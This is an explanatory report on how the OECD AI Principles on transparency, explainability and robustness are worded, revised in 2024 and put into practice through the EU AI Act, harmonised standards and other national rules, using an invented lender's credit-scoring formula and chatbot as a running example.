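# Transparency, explainability and robustness in international AI principles, and how they are put into practice

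## What the international commitments say

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 countries, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 and revised them in May 2024. The principles are non-binding. They were the first international standards on artificial intelligence that governments agreed on, and several later international texts repeat or adapt them.

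The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for those who build or run AI systems and five recommendations for governments. Principle 1.3, on transparency and explainability, concerns what people can find out about an AI system and its outputs. Principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety, concerns whether the system keeps working properly when something goes wrong. Principle 1.5, on accountability, has since 2024 also included duties to keep records and manage risk. Nearly every clause in these three principles depends on a word such as "meaningful" or "appropriate", which someone has to define in measurable terms before anyone can check whether a system complies.

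The OECD defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Its term "AI actor" covers anyone with an active role in the system's lifecycle, from design to retirement, including a company that only operates a system somebody else built. "Stakeholders" is a wider term that includes everyone a system affects, even indirectly.

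### Four terms and an invented lender

An invented lender makes the main terms easier to keep apart. Suppose it offers small consumer loans in an EU country and uses two AI systems. The first is a credit-scoring model that the lender built from its own repayment records. The model has two inputs: an applicant's monthly income in thousands of euros, and the number of payments the applicant missed in the past two years. It computes

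score = 50 + 10 × income − 15 × missed payments

and the lender grants the loan at 60 points or more. An applicant who earns €2,000 a month and has missed one payment scores 50 + 20 − 15 = 55, so the lender refuses. The second system is a chatbot that answers customers' questions about loans. It runs on a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform many different tasks and sit inside many systems), which the lender buys from another company and cannot inspect.

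Transparency means disclosing that AI is in use, how its makers built it, what it can do and where it fails. The invented lender is transparent if its application page tells people that a model scores them and that the model does badly with irregular incomes. Explainability means enabling people to understand how a particular output came about. The lender does this when it tells the refused applicant that the missed payment took 15 points off the score, which would otherwise have been 70. Interpretability is how well a person can follow a model's workings or correctly read its output. A person can work through the scoring formula by hand, but nobody at the lender can trace how the chatbot's model arrived at a sentence. Robustness means continuing to function appropriately under errors, changed conditions, misuse or attack. If the same applicant enters a yearly income of 24 instead of a monthly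 income of 2, the formula gives 275 points and the loan goes through unless the lender has built in a check.

A system can have one of these properties and lack the others. The invented formula is perfectly interpretable, but it still accepts the wrong income, and the lender could hide the formula's existence from every applicant. Documents also use the terms differently. The OECD's report to ministers (2024) put three things under transparency alone: telling users that they are dealing with an AI system, enabling them to interpret its outputs, and "in some cases" explaining the logic of a decision.

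### Principle 1.3: transparency and explainability

The principle opens with a general duty on AI actors to commit to transparency and "responsible disclosure". They should provide information that is "meaningful", "appropriate to the context" and "consistent with the state of art". These qualifiers apply to all four clauses that follow.

The principle calls for "meaningful" information but does not specify for whom. A regulator could use the weights in the lender's formula, while the refused applicant may want a single sentence. "Appropriate to the context" allows the amount of information to grow with the stakes, but in the first instance the AI actor decides what is appropriate. Because the information must also be consistent with the "state of art", what was good enough last year may fall short as methods of explanation improve. Where those methods are still poor, an AI actor can cite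 that as a reason for offering little. "Responsible" disclosure leaves some room to withhold information. The OECD's commentary, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, excludes source code and proprietary datasets from the general duty, partly because they may be trade secrets and partly because they may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome.

Clause i calls for information that fosters a general understanding of AI systems, "including their capabilities and limitations". It doesn't specify how detailed the account of the limitations has to be. A notice that the invented lender's chatbot "can make mistakes" would arguably be enough. So would a table of error rates by type of question, which would be far more useful.

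Under clause ii, AI actors should make stakeholders aware of their interactions with AI systems, including at work. A customer who types questions to a chatbot is clearly interacting with it, but the wording alone doesn't settle whether a loan applicant is interacting with a model that later scores their form out of sight. The OECD takes the broader view in its commentary, that people should learn when AI is used in a prediction, recommendation or decision as well as when they talk to a chatbot. It then loosens the duty by making disclosure proportionate to the importance of the interaction, and suggests that disclosure may in some cases become less desirable or less feasible as AI spreads.

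Clause iii, on explaining outputs, is the most heavily hedged of the four. "Where feasible and useful", AI actors should provide "plain and easy-to-understand information" on the sources of data or input, the factors, the processes "and/or" the logic behind the output, so that the people it affects can understand it. Read literally, the "and/or" would let the invented lender tell an applicant where the data came from without saying how the model weighed them.

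"Feasible" could mean technically possible or affordable, and the OECD's commentary supports either reading. It warns that requiring explanations may reduce accuracy, if developers have to cut a model down to a few variables that people can understand, and that the cost may fall hardest on small firms. It is also unclear who must find an explanation "useful", and a company that would rather not explain itself is a poor judge of that. The invented lender could not use either limit to avoid explaining its scoring model, since an explanation takes one sentence. For the chatbot, it could plausibly say that no faithful account of the model's reasoning is available.

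Under clause iv, AI actors should provide information that enables people adversely affected by a system to challenge its output. The clause does not include the qualifier "where feasible and useful", so an AI actor that cannot explain an output, or sees no use in doing so, should still give people what they need to contest it. The duty is not absolute, because the general qualifiers in the opening sentence still apply.

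How much that protects people depends on whether they can contest an output without knowing its basis. They often can when the error is factual. If the missed payment belongs to a different person with the same name, the refused applicant only has to see the inputs and know where to send a correction. But an applicant who thinks a 15-point penalty is too harsh is objecting to the model itself, and has to know the size of the penalty to do so. In such cases, clause iv seems to restore some of the explanation that clause iii lets an AI actor omit.

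The limit to feasible and useful cases is new. Under the 2019 wording, which the OECD reproduces in its report to ministers, AI actors were to enable people to challenge an outcome using plain information about "the factors, and the logic" behind it, with no such limit. The revision moved the plain information from the clause on challenging outcomes to the clause on understanding them. Everyone a system affects should now get this information, not only those it harms, but each person has a weaker claim to it. For a refused applicant, this looks like a loss. In the report's discussion of Principle 1.3, the OECD calls for "some clarifications" on what information AI actors should provide, but gives no argument for the new limit.

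A smaller change replaced "outcome" with "output". If the invented lender's model makes the decision by itself, the two are the same. If a loan officer uses the score to decide, the output is 55 points and the outcome is the refusal, so on a strict reading clause iv now covers only the score. Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, say that the plain information moved towards the clause on challenge and that "outcome" replaced "output", but the two official texts show the opposite in both cases.

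### Principle 1.4: robustness, security and safety

Principle 1.3 states that AI actors should provide information. Principle 1.4 states that AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe" and that mechanisms should "be in place", but it does not assign this work to anyone. If the invented lender's chatbot gives a customer dangerous financial advice, Principle 1.4 does not establish whether the lender or the supplier of the underlying model should have prevented it. Principle 1.5 makes AI actors accountable "based on their roles", which narrows the question but does not settle how two companies should divide the work.

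Under clause a, systems should function "appropriately" throughout their lifecycle and pose no "unreasonable" safety or security risks. The clause covers normal use, "foreseeable use or misuse" and "other adverse conditions". Each of these phrases needs a decision:

- "Appropriately" sets no level of performance. If 4 percent of the invented lender's borrowers default in an ordinary year and 9 percent in a recession, the model may or may not still be functioning appropriately.
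- "Foreseeable" depends on who is looking, and when. Customers who ask the chatbot how to overstate their income are easy to foresee. A method of attack that researchers publish next year is not, though it becomes so on publication.
- "Adverse conditions" has no upper bound, and nobody can test a system against everything.
- "Unreasonable" implies that some risk is acceptable, with no threshold and no indication of whether the company, its customers or a regulator sets one.

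The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* defines robustness as the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions, including digital security risks. That wording suggests attacks and breakdowns more than slow change. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Ethical principles*, which offers guidance for parliaments, is more explicit and asks that systems also be robust to changes in the environment they were designed for. For a credit model, slow change may well be the greater danger. The invented lender's formula can go wrong without any attack if missed payments stop predicting default as they did in the years the lender's records cover.

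Clause b, added in 2024, calls for mechanisms to override, repair or decommission a system safely if it risks causing "undue harm" or exhibits "undesired behaviour". The phrases "as appropriate" and "as needed" qualify this. "Undue" works much as "unreasonable" does in clause a. "Undesired" is broader, since it covers behaviour that does little harm, such as a chatbot being rude to customers. The clause also doesn't specify who may intervene. The OECD's summary of the revision describes systems that can be overridden "by human interaction", but the clause omits those words, so an automatic shut-off would seem to satisfy it.

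Under clause c, which is also new, mechanisms should be in place to "bolster information integrity" where "technically feasible" and with respect for freedom of expression. The OECD links information integrity to people's access to accurate, evidence-based and plural sources of information. The clause is aimed at systems that generate text, images and video, and has little relevance to a credit score. It could apply to the chatbot, but "bolster" requires no particular result, and the clause contains no method for weighing accuracy against free expression when they conflict.

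### What the 2024 revision changed, and why

The original text came from an expert group of more than 50 people from government, business, trade unions, civil society and research, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The OECD Council adopted it on 22 May 2019. In November 2023 the Council updated the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that it covers systems that generate content, and on 3 May 2024 it revised the principles.

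The OECD's report to ministers explains most of the changes. The clause on information integrity was a response to generative AI and to the fear that convincing synthetic content would spread disinformation. The clause on override followed discussion of humans losing control over AI systems, a main topic at the AI Safety Summit the United Kingdom convened in November 2023. The revision also added the word "security" to clause a, which in 2019 had mentioned only unreasonable safety risk.

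The revision's largest structural change was to move two duties from Principle 1.4 to Principle 1.5 because, the OECD argued, they apply to all the principles and not just to robustness. The first is traceability, which means keeping records of data, processes and decisions so that someone can later analyse an output. The invented lender, for example, would store the inputs, the score and the version of the formula for every application. The second is systematic risk management at each phase of the lifecycle. Both duties kept their qualifiers. Traceability should be "appropriate to the context" and in line with the state of the art, and risk management depends on an AI actor's role, context and "ability to act".

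The argument for the move is sound, because the hypothetical lender needs its records as much to answer a refused applicant as to investigate a malfunction. But Principle 1.4, read alone, now calls for systems that work properly and does not mention the records that would show whether they do.

The move also affects how analysts count rules. Giardini and Fritz had sorted 74 types of regulatory requirement from AI rules around the world under the OECD principles. When they re-sorted them to fit the revision, the share under accountability rose by 8 percent to 32 percent, and the share under robustness, security and safety fell by 7 percent overall and by 19 percent for Canada, although no country had changed a law. A comparison of how much governments regulate robustness can therefore depend on which edition of the principles the analyst used.

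### Legal force and adherents

The OECD AI Principles are a Recommendation, which does not bind OECD members as a Decision would. The OECD describes a Recommendation as a political commitment and expects that those who adhere "will do their best to implement" it. Only governments and the European Union can adhere. The Recommendation also "calls on" AI actors to follow the principles, but companies do not sign it, and a refused loan applicant cannot sue a lender for breaching Principle 1.3. The OECD's 2026 due diligence guidance for companies is also voluntary.

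OECD's *Evolving with innovation* justifies this arrangement by saying that countries differ and each can carry out the principles in its own way and at its own pace. This flexibility probably helped to bring in so many governments. But it also means that two adherents can have very different rules, or one of them hardly any, and both can claim to honour the same text. Adherence does have some practical consequences. According to OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, a country must adhere before it can join the Global Partnership on AI, an international body for cooperation on AI. Lawmakers have also drawn on the Recommendation, and the EU's AI Act, which is binding, uses the OECD's definition of an AI system.

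The OECD Recommendation on AI has 47 or 48 adherents. Agence Europe reported 42 signatories in May 2019, including the United States but not China. By December 2023 there were 46, comprising the 38 OECD members and eight other countries. The OECD's total in May 2024 was 47, including the European Union, and its overview page still listed 47 in August 2026. However, Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, and the Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) counted it as one of ten adherents from outside the OECD, which would make 48. The most likely explanation is that the OECD has not updated its page.

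### How the other international texts compare

The G20, the forum of the largest economies, welcomed its own non-binding AI Principles in June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted its principles. The G20 text repeats the OECD's 2019 clauses on transparency and robustness almost word for word. It therefore has the older clause on challenging an AI system's outcomes, with no feasibility limit, and nothing on overriding or decommissioning a system. Its main addition is the political support of China, which belongs to the G20 but has not adhered to the OECD Recommendation.

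UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. The Recommendation is clearer than the OECD's text about when people should be told that AI is being used. They should be told when a decision is based on AI, even if they did not interact with an AI system, and should be able to ask the responsible company or public body for an explanation. The Recommendation also accepts that transparency may have to be limited to protect privacy, safety or security. It covers robustness under safety and security, not under a separate heading. It does not bind states either.

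The G7's Hiroshima Code of Conduct (2023) is for organisations that develop advanced AI systems, so it would apply to the supplier of the invented lender's chatbot model, not to the lender. Under the code, developers should look for risks and weaknesses before and after release, including through red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. They should also publish what their systems can do, where they fail, and which uses are appropriate. The code has no equivalent of the OECD's clauses on explaining or challenging an individual output. Both the code and the OECD's reporting framework for it are voluntary.

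The only treaty in the group is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024. States that join must ensure "adequate" transparency and oversight and take measures to promote the reliability of AI systems. Where a system can significantly affect human rights, the people concerned should receive enough information to contest a decision. The treaty's "adequate" is about as vague as the OECD's "appropriate". The duties also fall on states, which have some choice in how they apply them to private companies, so the convention would affect the invented lender only through national law. The convention binds no state until it enters into force. A draft resolution of 8 September 2026, in the Council of Europe committee report *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of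 artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026), still urged governments to ratify it so that this could happen.

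## Finding the laws and standards that give the commitments force

The OECD principles do not bind companies, so a company has to look to the law for its duties on transparency and robustness. Those duties depend on where the company operates, what role it plays and what it uses the AI system for. The EU's AI Act is the fullest example. It has an article for almost every clause of Principles 1.3 and 1.4, and European standards bodies are writing technical standards to go with it. By late 2026, only one of those standards had legal effect, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

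### Working out which duties apply

The Act covers only AI systems, and its recitals exclude programs that merely carry out rules people wrote. The invented lender derived the weights of 10 and 15 from repayment records, so its scoring formula is probably an AI system. It probably would not be one if a loan officer had picked the weights from experience. With two inputs, the formula is a borderline case, so a cautious lender would assume that the Act applies.

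The law firm Cooley notes that the Act also covers companies outside the EU if they put a system on the EU market or if people use its outputs in the EU.

The next step is to establish whether the company is a provider, a deployer or both. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and a deployer uses it under its own authority. The invented lender is both for its scoring model and for the chatbot, which it built and offers under its own name, while the supplier is the provider of the chatbot's underlying model. A bank that bought a finished chatbot would only be a deployer. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported that deployers must tell customers about chatbots, but Article 50(1) of the Act puts that duty on providers. The invented lender has the duty either way because it is both, but for the bank that bought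 its chatbot, the vendor must build in the notice.

The heaviest duties depend on how a system is used. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as an example of a high-risk use. A provider may argue that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, but must then document that assessment and register the system. The lender can't use this exemption for its credit scoring, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, and scoring applicants on their income and payment record is profiling. The chatbot is not high-risk as long as it only answers questions, but it could become so if the lender let it decide which customers may apply for a loan.

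### From principle to presumption of conformity

Robustness shows how a principle is meant to become something a company can test. Principle 1.4 calls for robust systems. Article 15 of the Act makes robustness a duty for providers of high-risk systems, but sets no threshold for meeting it. To provide the detail, the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that explain how to meet a law. The request covers ten areas, including robustness. A joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts, with experts who join through their national standards institutes. The Commission then checks each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

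Once a standard is cited, a provider that follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission, this means that public authorities have to prove that the system breaks the law. The presumption covers only the requirements of the Act that appear in an annex mapping them to the standard's clauses.

Providers don't have to use the standards, but one that doesn't must make its own case that its system is robust enough, and an authority may reject that case. For credit scoring, nobody outside the company has to approve the case in advance. According to the European Union, biometric systems are currently the only stand-alone high-risk systems that may need assessment by an outside body.

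The Act takes this arrangement from product safety law, as *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out. The arrangement works best where engineers already agree on what to measure. They have no such agreement on how far a credit model's error rate may rise in a recession, so a committee that set a limit would be making a policy decision as well as a technical one.

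For several OECD commitments, no standard is on the way at all:

| OECD commitment | AI Act | Harmonised standard | State in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe capabilities and limitations (1.3) | Article 13 | 18229-2, transparency | Draft |
| Tell people that AI is involved (1.3) | Article 50 | None requested | – |
| Explain outputs and allow challenge (1.3) | Article 86 | None requested | – |
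| Robustness (1.4) | Article 15 | 18229-5, robustness | Project begun in August |
| Override (1.4) | Article 14 | 18229-3, human oversight | Draft |
| Traceability (1.5) | Article 12 | 18229-1, logging | Draft |
| Risk management (1.5) | Article 9 | 18228, risk management | Draft |
| Accountability in general (1.5) | Article 17 | EN 18286, quality management | Cited in October |

The request includes an item on transparency, but it concerns the information that providers give to a system's users. For a high-risk system, those users are deployers such as banks, not loan applicants. The duties that a refused applicant would care about most are set out in an article of the law, but no standard defines what is enough to meet them.

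The supplier of the chatbot's model has no harmonised standard to follow either. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. The Commission points suppliers to a voluntary Code of Practice instead. Following the code can help a supplier show that it complies, but does not give it a presumption of conformity.

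### How far the standards have got

The Commission's May 2023 request set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed it, then missed an extended deadline of August 2025. In October 2025 they shortened their procedure. Normally, national members and stakeholders comment on a draft during an enquiry, and a formal vote follows. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft with a positive enquiry would now skip the vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. The two bodies called this exceptional and temporary. The change saves months, but a first edition can now be published with faults that reviewers have already pointed out, and still earn a presumption of conformity once the Commission cites it.

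The first standard adopted in support of the Act was EN 18286, on quality management systems for providers. CEN-CENELEC announced it in July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. A week after the citation, the European Parliament still listed every other standard as under development.

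Progress on robustness is harder to follow because the numbering has changed. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, once listed the "AI trustworthiness framework" in two parts, with logging, transparency and human oversight in the first and accuracy and robustness in the second. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute, shows that a comment period on the second part closed on 6 January 2026. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) listed logging, transparency and human oversight as three separate drafts and no longer listed robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry from the German standards institute, shows that a new project for part 5, "Robustness", began on 4 August 2026.

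The committee most likely dropped the joint draft after the comments came in and restarted robustness as a separate part. But the catalogue entries contain only titles and dates, so the new project may be largely existing text with a new number.

EN 18286 took about eleven months from the planned start of its enquiry to its citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, a robustness standard would have to reach enquiry around the end of 2026 to be cited by 2 December 2027, when the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin. A committee working from existing text could conceivably meet that date, but one that started from scratch in August would be unlikely to.

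If standards are late, the Commission can adopt its own common specifications as a fallback. In October 2026 it proposed clearer rules for using them and firmer deadlines for the standards it requests. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the proposal aims to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. Even four years would have been too slow for the AI standards, which the original request gave CEN and CENELEC less than two years to write.

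On 27 November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request is reasonable if outsiders must piece together the fate of the robustness draft from national catalogues, because they can hardly object to choices they can't see, and committees like this one decide much of what the principles leave open.

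### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

Companies can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. An auditor checks how the company manages AI, including whether it has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews its own work. The auditor does not measure how well any AI system performs.

Suppose the invented lender has such a certificate. The auditor can confirm that the lender's procedures require staff to test the scoring model every year, and that staff do so. The model could still give 275 points to an applicant who enters a yearly income in the monthly field, because nobody thought to test for that mistake. The certificate has some value as evidence that the lender tests regularly, which makes it more likely to find the fault eventually, but it doesn't show that the model is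 robust.

The certificate also does not give a presumption of conformity in the EU. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that the EU's AI Office had concluded by May 2024 that the international standard did not fully match the Act. The European Commission also says that the standard's goals and definitions do not fully match the Act's, and it requested EN 18286 for that reason.

EN 18286 fits the law better, but it is a management standard too. The Commission's request treats robustness as a separate area, so a provider could comply fully with EN 18286 and still have no presumption that its model is robust. The ISO/IEC 24029 series is closer to what a tester needs because it covers assessing the robustness of neural networks. However, the lender's formula is not a neural network, and the EU has not cited the series.

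### The calendar after the Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start. It left some dates alone and moved others:

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first prohibitions and the duty on staff AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
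| 2 August 2026 | Notice that people are dealing with AI; machine-readable marking of generated content for systems that are new to the market |
| 2 December 2026 | The same marking for systems on the market before 2 August 2026; new bans on AI for non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring and recruitment |
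| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Notice and marking are easy to confuse, but only the marking of content had a grace period, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains. A company that treated the Omnibus as a general pause would have been late with its chatbot notice from August.

The start date for Article 86, on explaining decisions, is less clear. The Omnibus postpones three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the article concerns decisions that rely on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. So people probably cannot rely on Article 86 before December 2027, though a court could read it differently.

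The European Union also lets a provider keep supplying a high-risk system without meeting the new duties if it lawfully put at least one unit of the same type and model on the market or into service before the relevant date. The exemption ends if the design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### The case for and against the delay

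The European Union attributed the postponement mainly to delays in the standards and in setting up the national authorities and assessment procedures that the Act depends on. Companies would have had to comply without knowing what an authority would accept, at a cost the legislators thought disproportionate. Clancy reported that banks welcomed the extra time. Small firms probably had the most to gain, since small lenders often can't pay lawyers and engineers to build their own case for compliance, as a large bank can.

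Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and imposes excessive requirements on high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem. Companies will face the same requirements in December 2027.

People affected by these systems have a different objection. The standards are voluntary, so their absence made compliance harder but not impossible. Applicants and job-seekers must wait another 16 months for protections the EU had promised them. Some will wait much longer, because the exemption for existing systems covers every high-risk system that a company launches in the meantime, until its design changes significantly.

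The case for delay is strong for robustness requirements, because a company doesn't know what level an authority would accept, but much weaker for duties to inform. A provider can write down that its model performs poorly for people with irregular incomes without waiting for a European standard. The legislators could have let such duties start on time, but they postponed all the requirements together.

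The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk duties once the standards and other support were ready, or on a final date at the latest. Parliament and the member states instead chose fixed dates that don't depend on the standards or other support, so that companies can plan. If the robustness standard is late again, the robustness duty will start without it, and the 2026 argument about timing will resume.

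### Korea, Japan and the American states

South Korea eased companies in by delaying fines, while the EU postponed the duties themselves. Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and classes loan screening as a "high-impact" use. Companies must tell users in advance that they use such a system and, as far as is technically feasible, explain the main criteria behind a result. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (less than €20,000). Korean applicants therefore got their rights sooner than applicants in the EU, but companies risk little by ignoring them.

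Japan relies mainly on guidance. Two ministries issued its AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024. The guidelines give separate advice to developers, providers and business users, and cover transparency and safety in far more detail than the OECD does. They are voluntary, and the AI law that Japan passed in 2025 contains no penalties. A Japanese lender must still obey ordinary financial and data protection law, but nobody could fine it merely for departing from the guidelines.

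American states have passed narrower laws, which differ in what they cover. A California law in force since January 2026 applies to developers of the most powerful models and requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It could apply to the supplier of the chatbot's model but not to the hypothetical lender. Utah requires a business to disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI if the customer clearly asks. The lender's chatbot would therefore only have to answer honestly when asked in Utah, whereas the EU expects a notice even if nobody asks.

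### The invented lender in December 2026

The chatbot's notice has been due since 2 August. If the lender launched the chatbot before that date, it has had to mark the chatbot's generated text since 2 December. Both duties apply to the lender even though another company supplies the model, because the lender is the provider of the chatbot.

The lender's scoring formula is already in service, so the lender could leave it unchanged and stay outside the high-risk duties after 2 December 2027. That would probably be unwise, because a credit formula needs new weights when missed payments stop predicting default as they used to. The exemption gives the lender a reason not to make such updates, which undermines the robustness the law is meant to secure.

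It is also unclear how much the lender could change without losing the exemption. Adding a third input, such as the applicant's existing debt, looks like a significant change to the design. Raising the penalty for a missed payment from 15 points to 20 might also be one, since it would alter who gets a loan, and the recital that explains the exemption sets no threshold. A lender that expects to adjust its formula at all should plan to comply in full.

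It can start on part of the work now. EN 18286 sets out what a quality management system should contain, and the Omnibus allows a simplified version for small and medium-sized companies. For robustness, it will have to choose its own tests and limits, record its reasons, and be ready to revise them when the European standard appears. Its supervisor will probably be the national financial authority, since the Omnibus keeps financial institutions largely under their existing supervisors.

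In the meantime, refused applicants have rights under other EU laws. Data protection law already gives people rights over companies' fully automated decisions. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, lets borrowers ask for an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them automatically. This lender's duty to explain a refusal therefore began about a year before the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, and it holds whether or not the formula counts as AI.

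## Turning the wording into requirements that can be checked

Until a harmonised standard for robustness appears, the invented lender has to write its own tests, and it can't test directly against the OECD principles. No experiment can show whether a credit model functions "appropriately". The lender first needs a requirement, meaning a statement that a test can show to be true or false. To write one, it has to settle six things:

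1. **Property:** what should hold.
2. **Conditions:** the circumstances in which it should hold.
3. **Measure:** what the lender will count or observe.
4. **Threshold:** the result that counts as a pass.
5. **Evidence:** the record that lets somebody else check the result.
6. **Person responsible:** who runs the test and has to act if the system fails it.

The lender should fix the threshold before it runs the test. Otherwise it can pick a number that it has already reached.

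The table applies the six steps to one clause on robustness and one on transparency. The lender is invented, and so are the choices and figures in the table and in the examples below.

| Step | Robustness (1.4, clause a) | Transparency (1.3, clause i) |
|---|---|---|
| Property | A small slip in the income field does not decide who gets a loan | Applicants understand where the formula does badly |
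| Conditions | Errors of up to 10 percent in the stated income | One reading of the application page, on a phone, before applying |
| Measure | Share of past decisions that change when staff insert such errors | Share of test readers who can name the formula's main weakness |
| Threshold | At most 2 percent | At least 80 percent |
| Evidence | Dated report with the data, the formula's version and the result | Dated copy of the page, the question and the answers |
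| Person responsible | Head of credit risk | Head of customer service |

### Robustness: a slip in the income field

Principle 1.4 helps with the first two steps. Clause a covers foreseeable use and misuse, and a lender can easily foresee that applicants will round up their incomes or hit a wrong key. The lender still has to choose which of many possible errors to cover. For instance, entering a yearly income in the monthly field needs its own requirement, because the formula would then lend to someone who earns €2,000 a month and has missed 15 payments.

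Every thousand euros of monthly income is worth 10 points, so a smaller error of 10 percent moves the score by one point for each thousand euros the applicant earns. Someone who earns €2,500 and has missed one payment scores exactly 60 and gets the loan. If that person types €2,250, the score is 57.5 and the lender refuses.

Choosing the measure is harder. Suppose the lender takes 1,000 past applications from people who earn up to €5,000 a month, adds a random error of up to 10 percent to each income, and finds that 30 decisions change, or 3 percent of all applications. Such an error moves a score by 5 points at most, so it can change the decision only for people who scored within 5 points of the pass mark. If there are 200 of them, the rate in that group is 15 percent. Both figures are correct, and clause a gives no reason to report one rather than the other.

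Another common measure, the change in the model's accuracy, could miss the problem. The lender knows whether people repaid only if it gave them a loan. Suppose 20 of the 30 changed decisions concern people who were given loans, of whom ten repaid and ten defaulted. With the errors added, the formula wrongly refuses the ten who repaid and rightly refuses the ten who defaulted. Its measured accuracy is unchanged, although all 20 received a different decision.

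The principle doesn't specify a threshold, and "appropriately" is compatible with a limit of either 2 or 5 percent of all applications. Under the 5 percent limit, the formula passes and nothing changes, but under the 2 percent limit it fails and the lender has to act, for example by asking everyone near the pass mark for a payslip.

The lender can turn to the traceability clause in Principle 1.5 for the evidence, but that principle does not specify which employee should be able to stop the model.

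### Transparency: what applicants understand

Clause i of Principle 1.3 calls for information that fosters a general understanding of the system, so a natural check is to measure what readers understand. Suppose the lender's application page warns that the formula is less reliable for people whose income varies from month to month. The lender shows the page to 50 people and asks them whom the formula is most likely to misjudge. If 31 of them (62 percent) answer correctly, the lender has to rewrite the page.

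Many companies would probably prefer a simpler requirement that the page contain a warning. Anyone can check that in a minute, but a warning in small print at the bottom of the page would also pass. Transparency requirements that are easier to check tend to provide less evidence that anybody learned anything.

The principle does not specify what share of readers must understand the warning, or how badly the formula must perform before its weakness counts as a limitation. If the formula misjudges 6 percent of borrowers with steady incomes and 9 percent of those with irregular ones, the lender could report the difference or dismiss it as ordinary variation, and it has a commercial reason to dismiss it.

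### The OECD's guidance for companies

In February 2026 the OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which is meant to help companies put the principles into practice. It applies an existing method from the OECD's voluntary guidelines for multinational enterprises. Due diligence here means the process by which a company finds the harm it may be involved in, deals with it and accounts for what it did. The process has six steps:

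1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management systems.
2. Identify and assess actual and potential harms.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce them.
4. Track whether the measures work.
5. Communicate what the company has done.
6. Provide or support a remedy where the company caused or contributed to harm.

These steps organise a company's work as a whole, and the company is supposed to carry them out simultaneously and repeatedly. The six-part conversion above would fit mainly within steps 2 to 4.

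The OECD sorts companies into three groups by what they do. Group 1 companies supply inputs such as data, computing power or money. Group 2 companies design, build, deploy or operate AI systems, and Group 3 companies use them in their own business. A company can belong to several groups. The invented lender is in Group 2 for its scoring formula and in Group 3 because it uses the formula to run its business. Readers who know EU law may misread the word "deploying", which the OECD uses to mean making a system available, while an EU "deployer" corresponds roughly to Group 3.

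How much a company should do also depends on its part in the harm. The OECD gives the example of a firm that sells software for monitoring workers. If it sells to a customer known for unlawful union-busting, and the customer uses the software to dismiss organisers, the seller has contributed to the harm and should help to remedy it. If a university buys the software for a study and then secretly monitors its staff, the seller has not contributed, because it could not have foreseen this. A company that is only linked to a harm through a business partner should use its influence on that partner. This advice is weak for the lender's chatbot, because a small lender has hardly any influence over the supplier of a general-purpose model. The OECD concedes that customers may find such suppliers difficult or impossible to leave, and suggests that those who stay keep monitoring the problem and review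 their decision.

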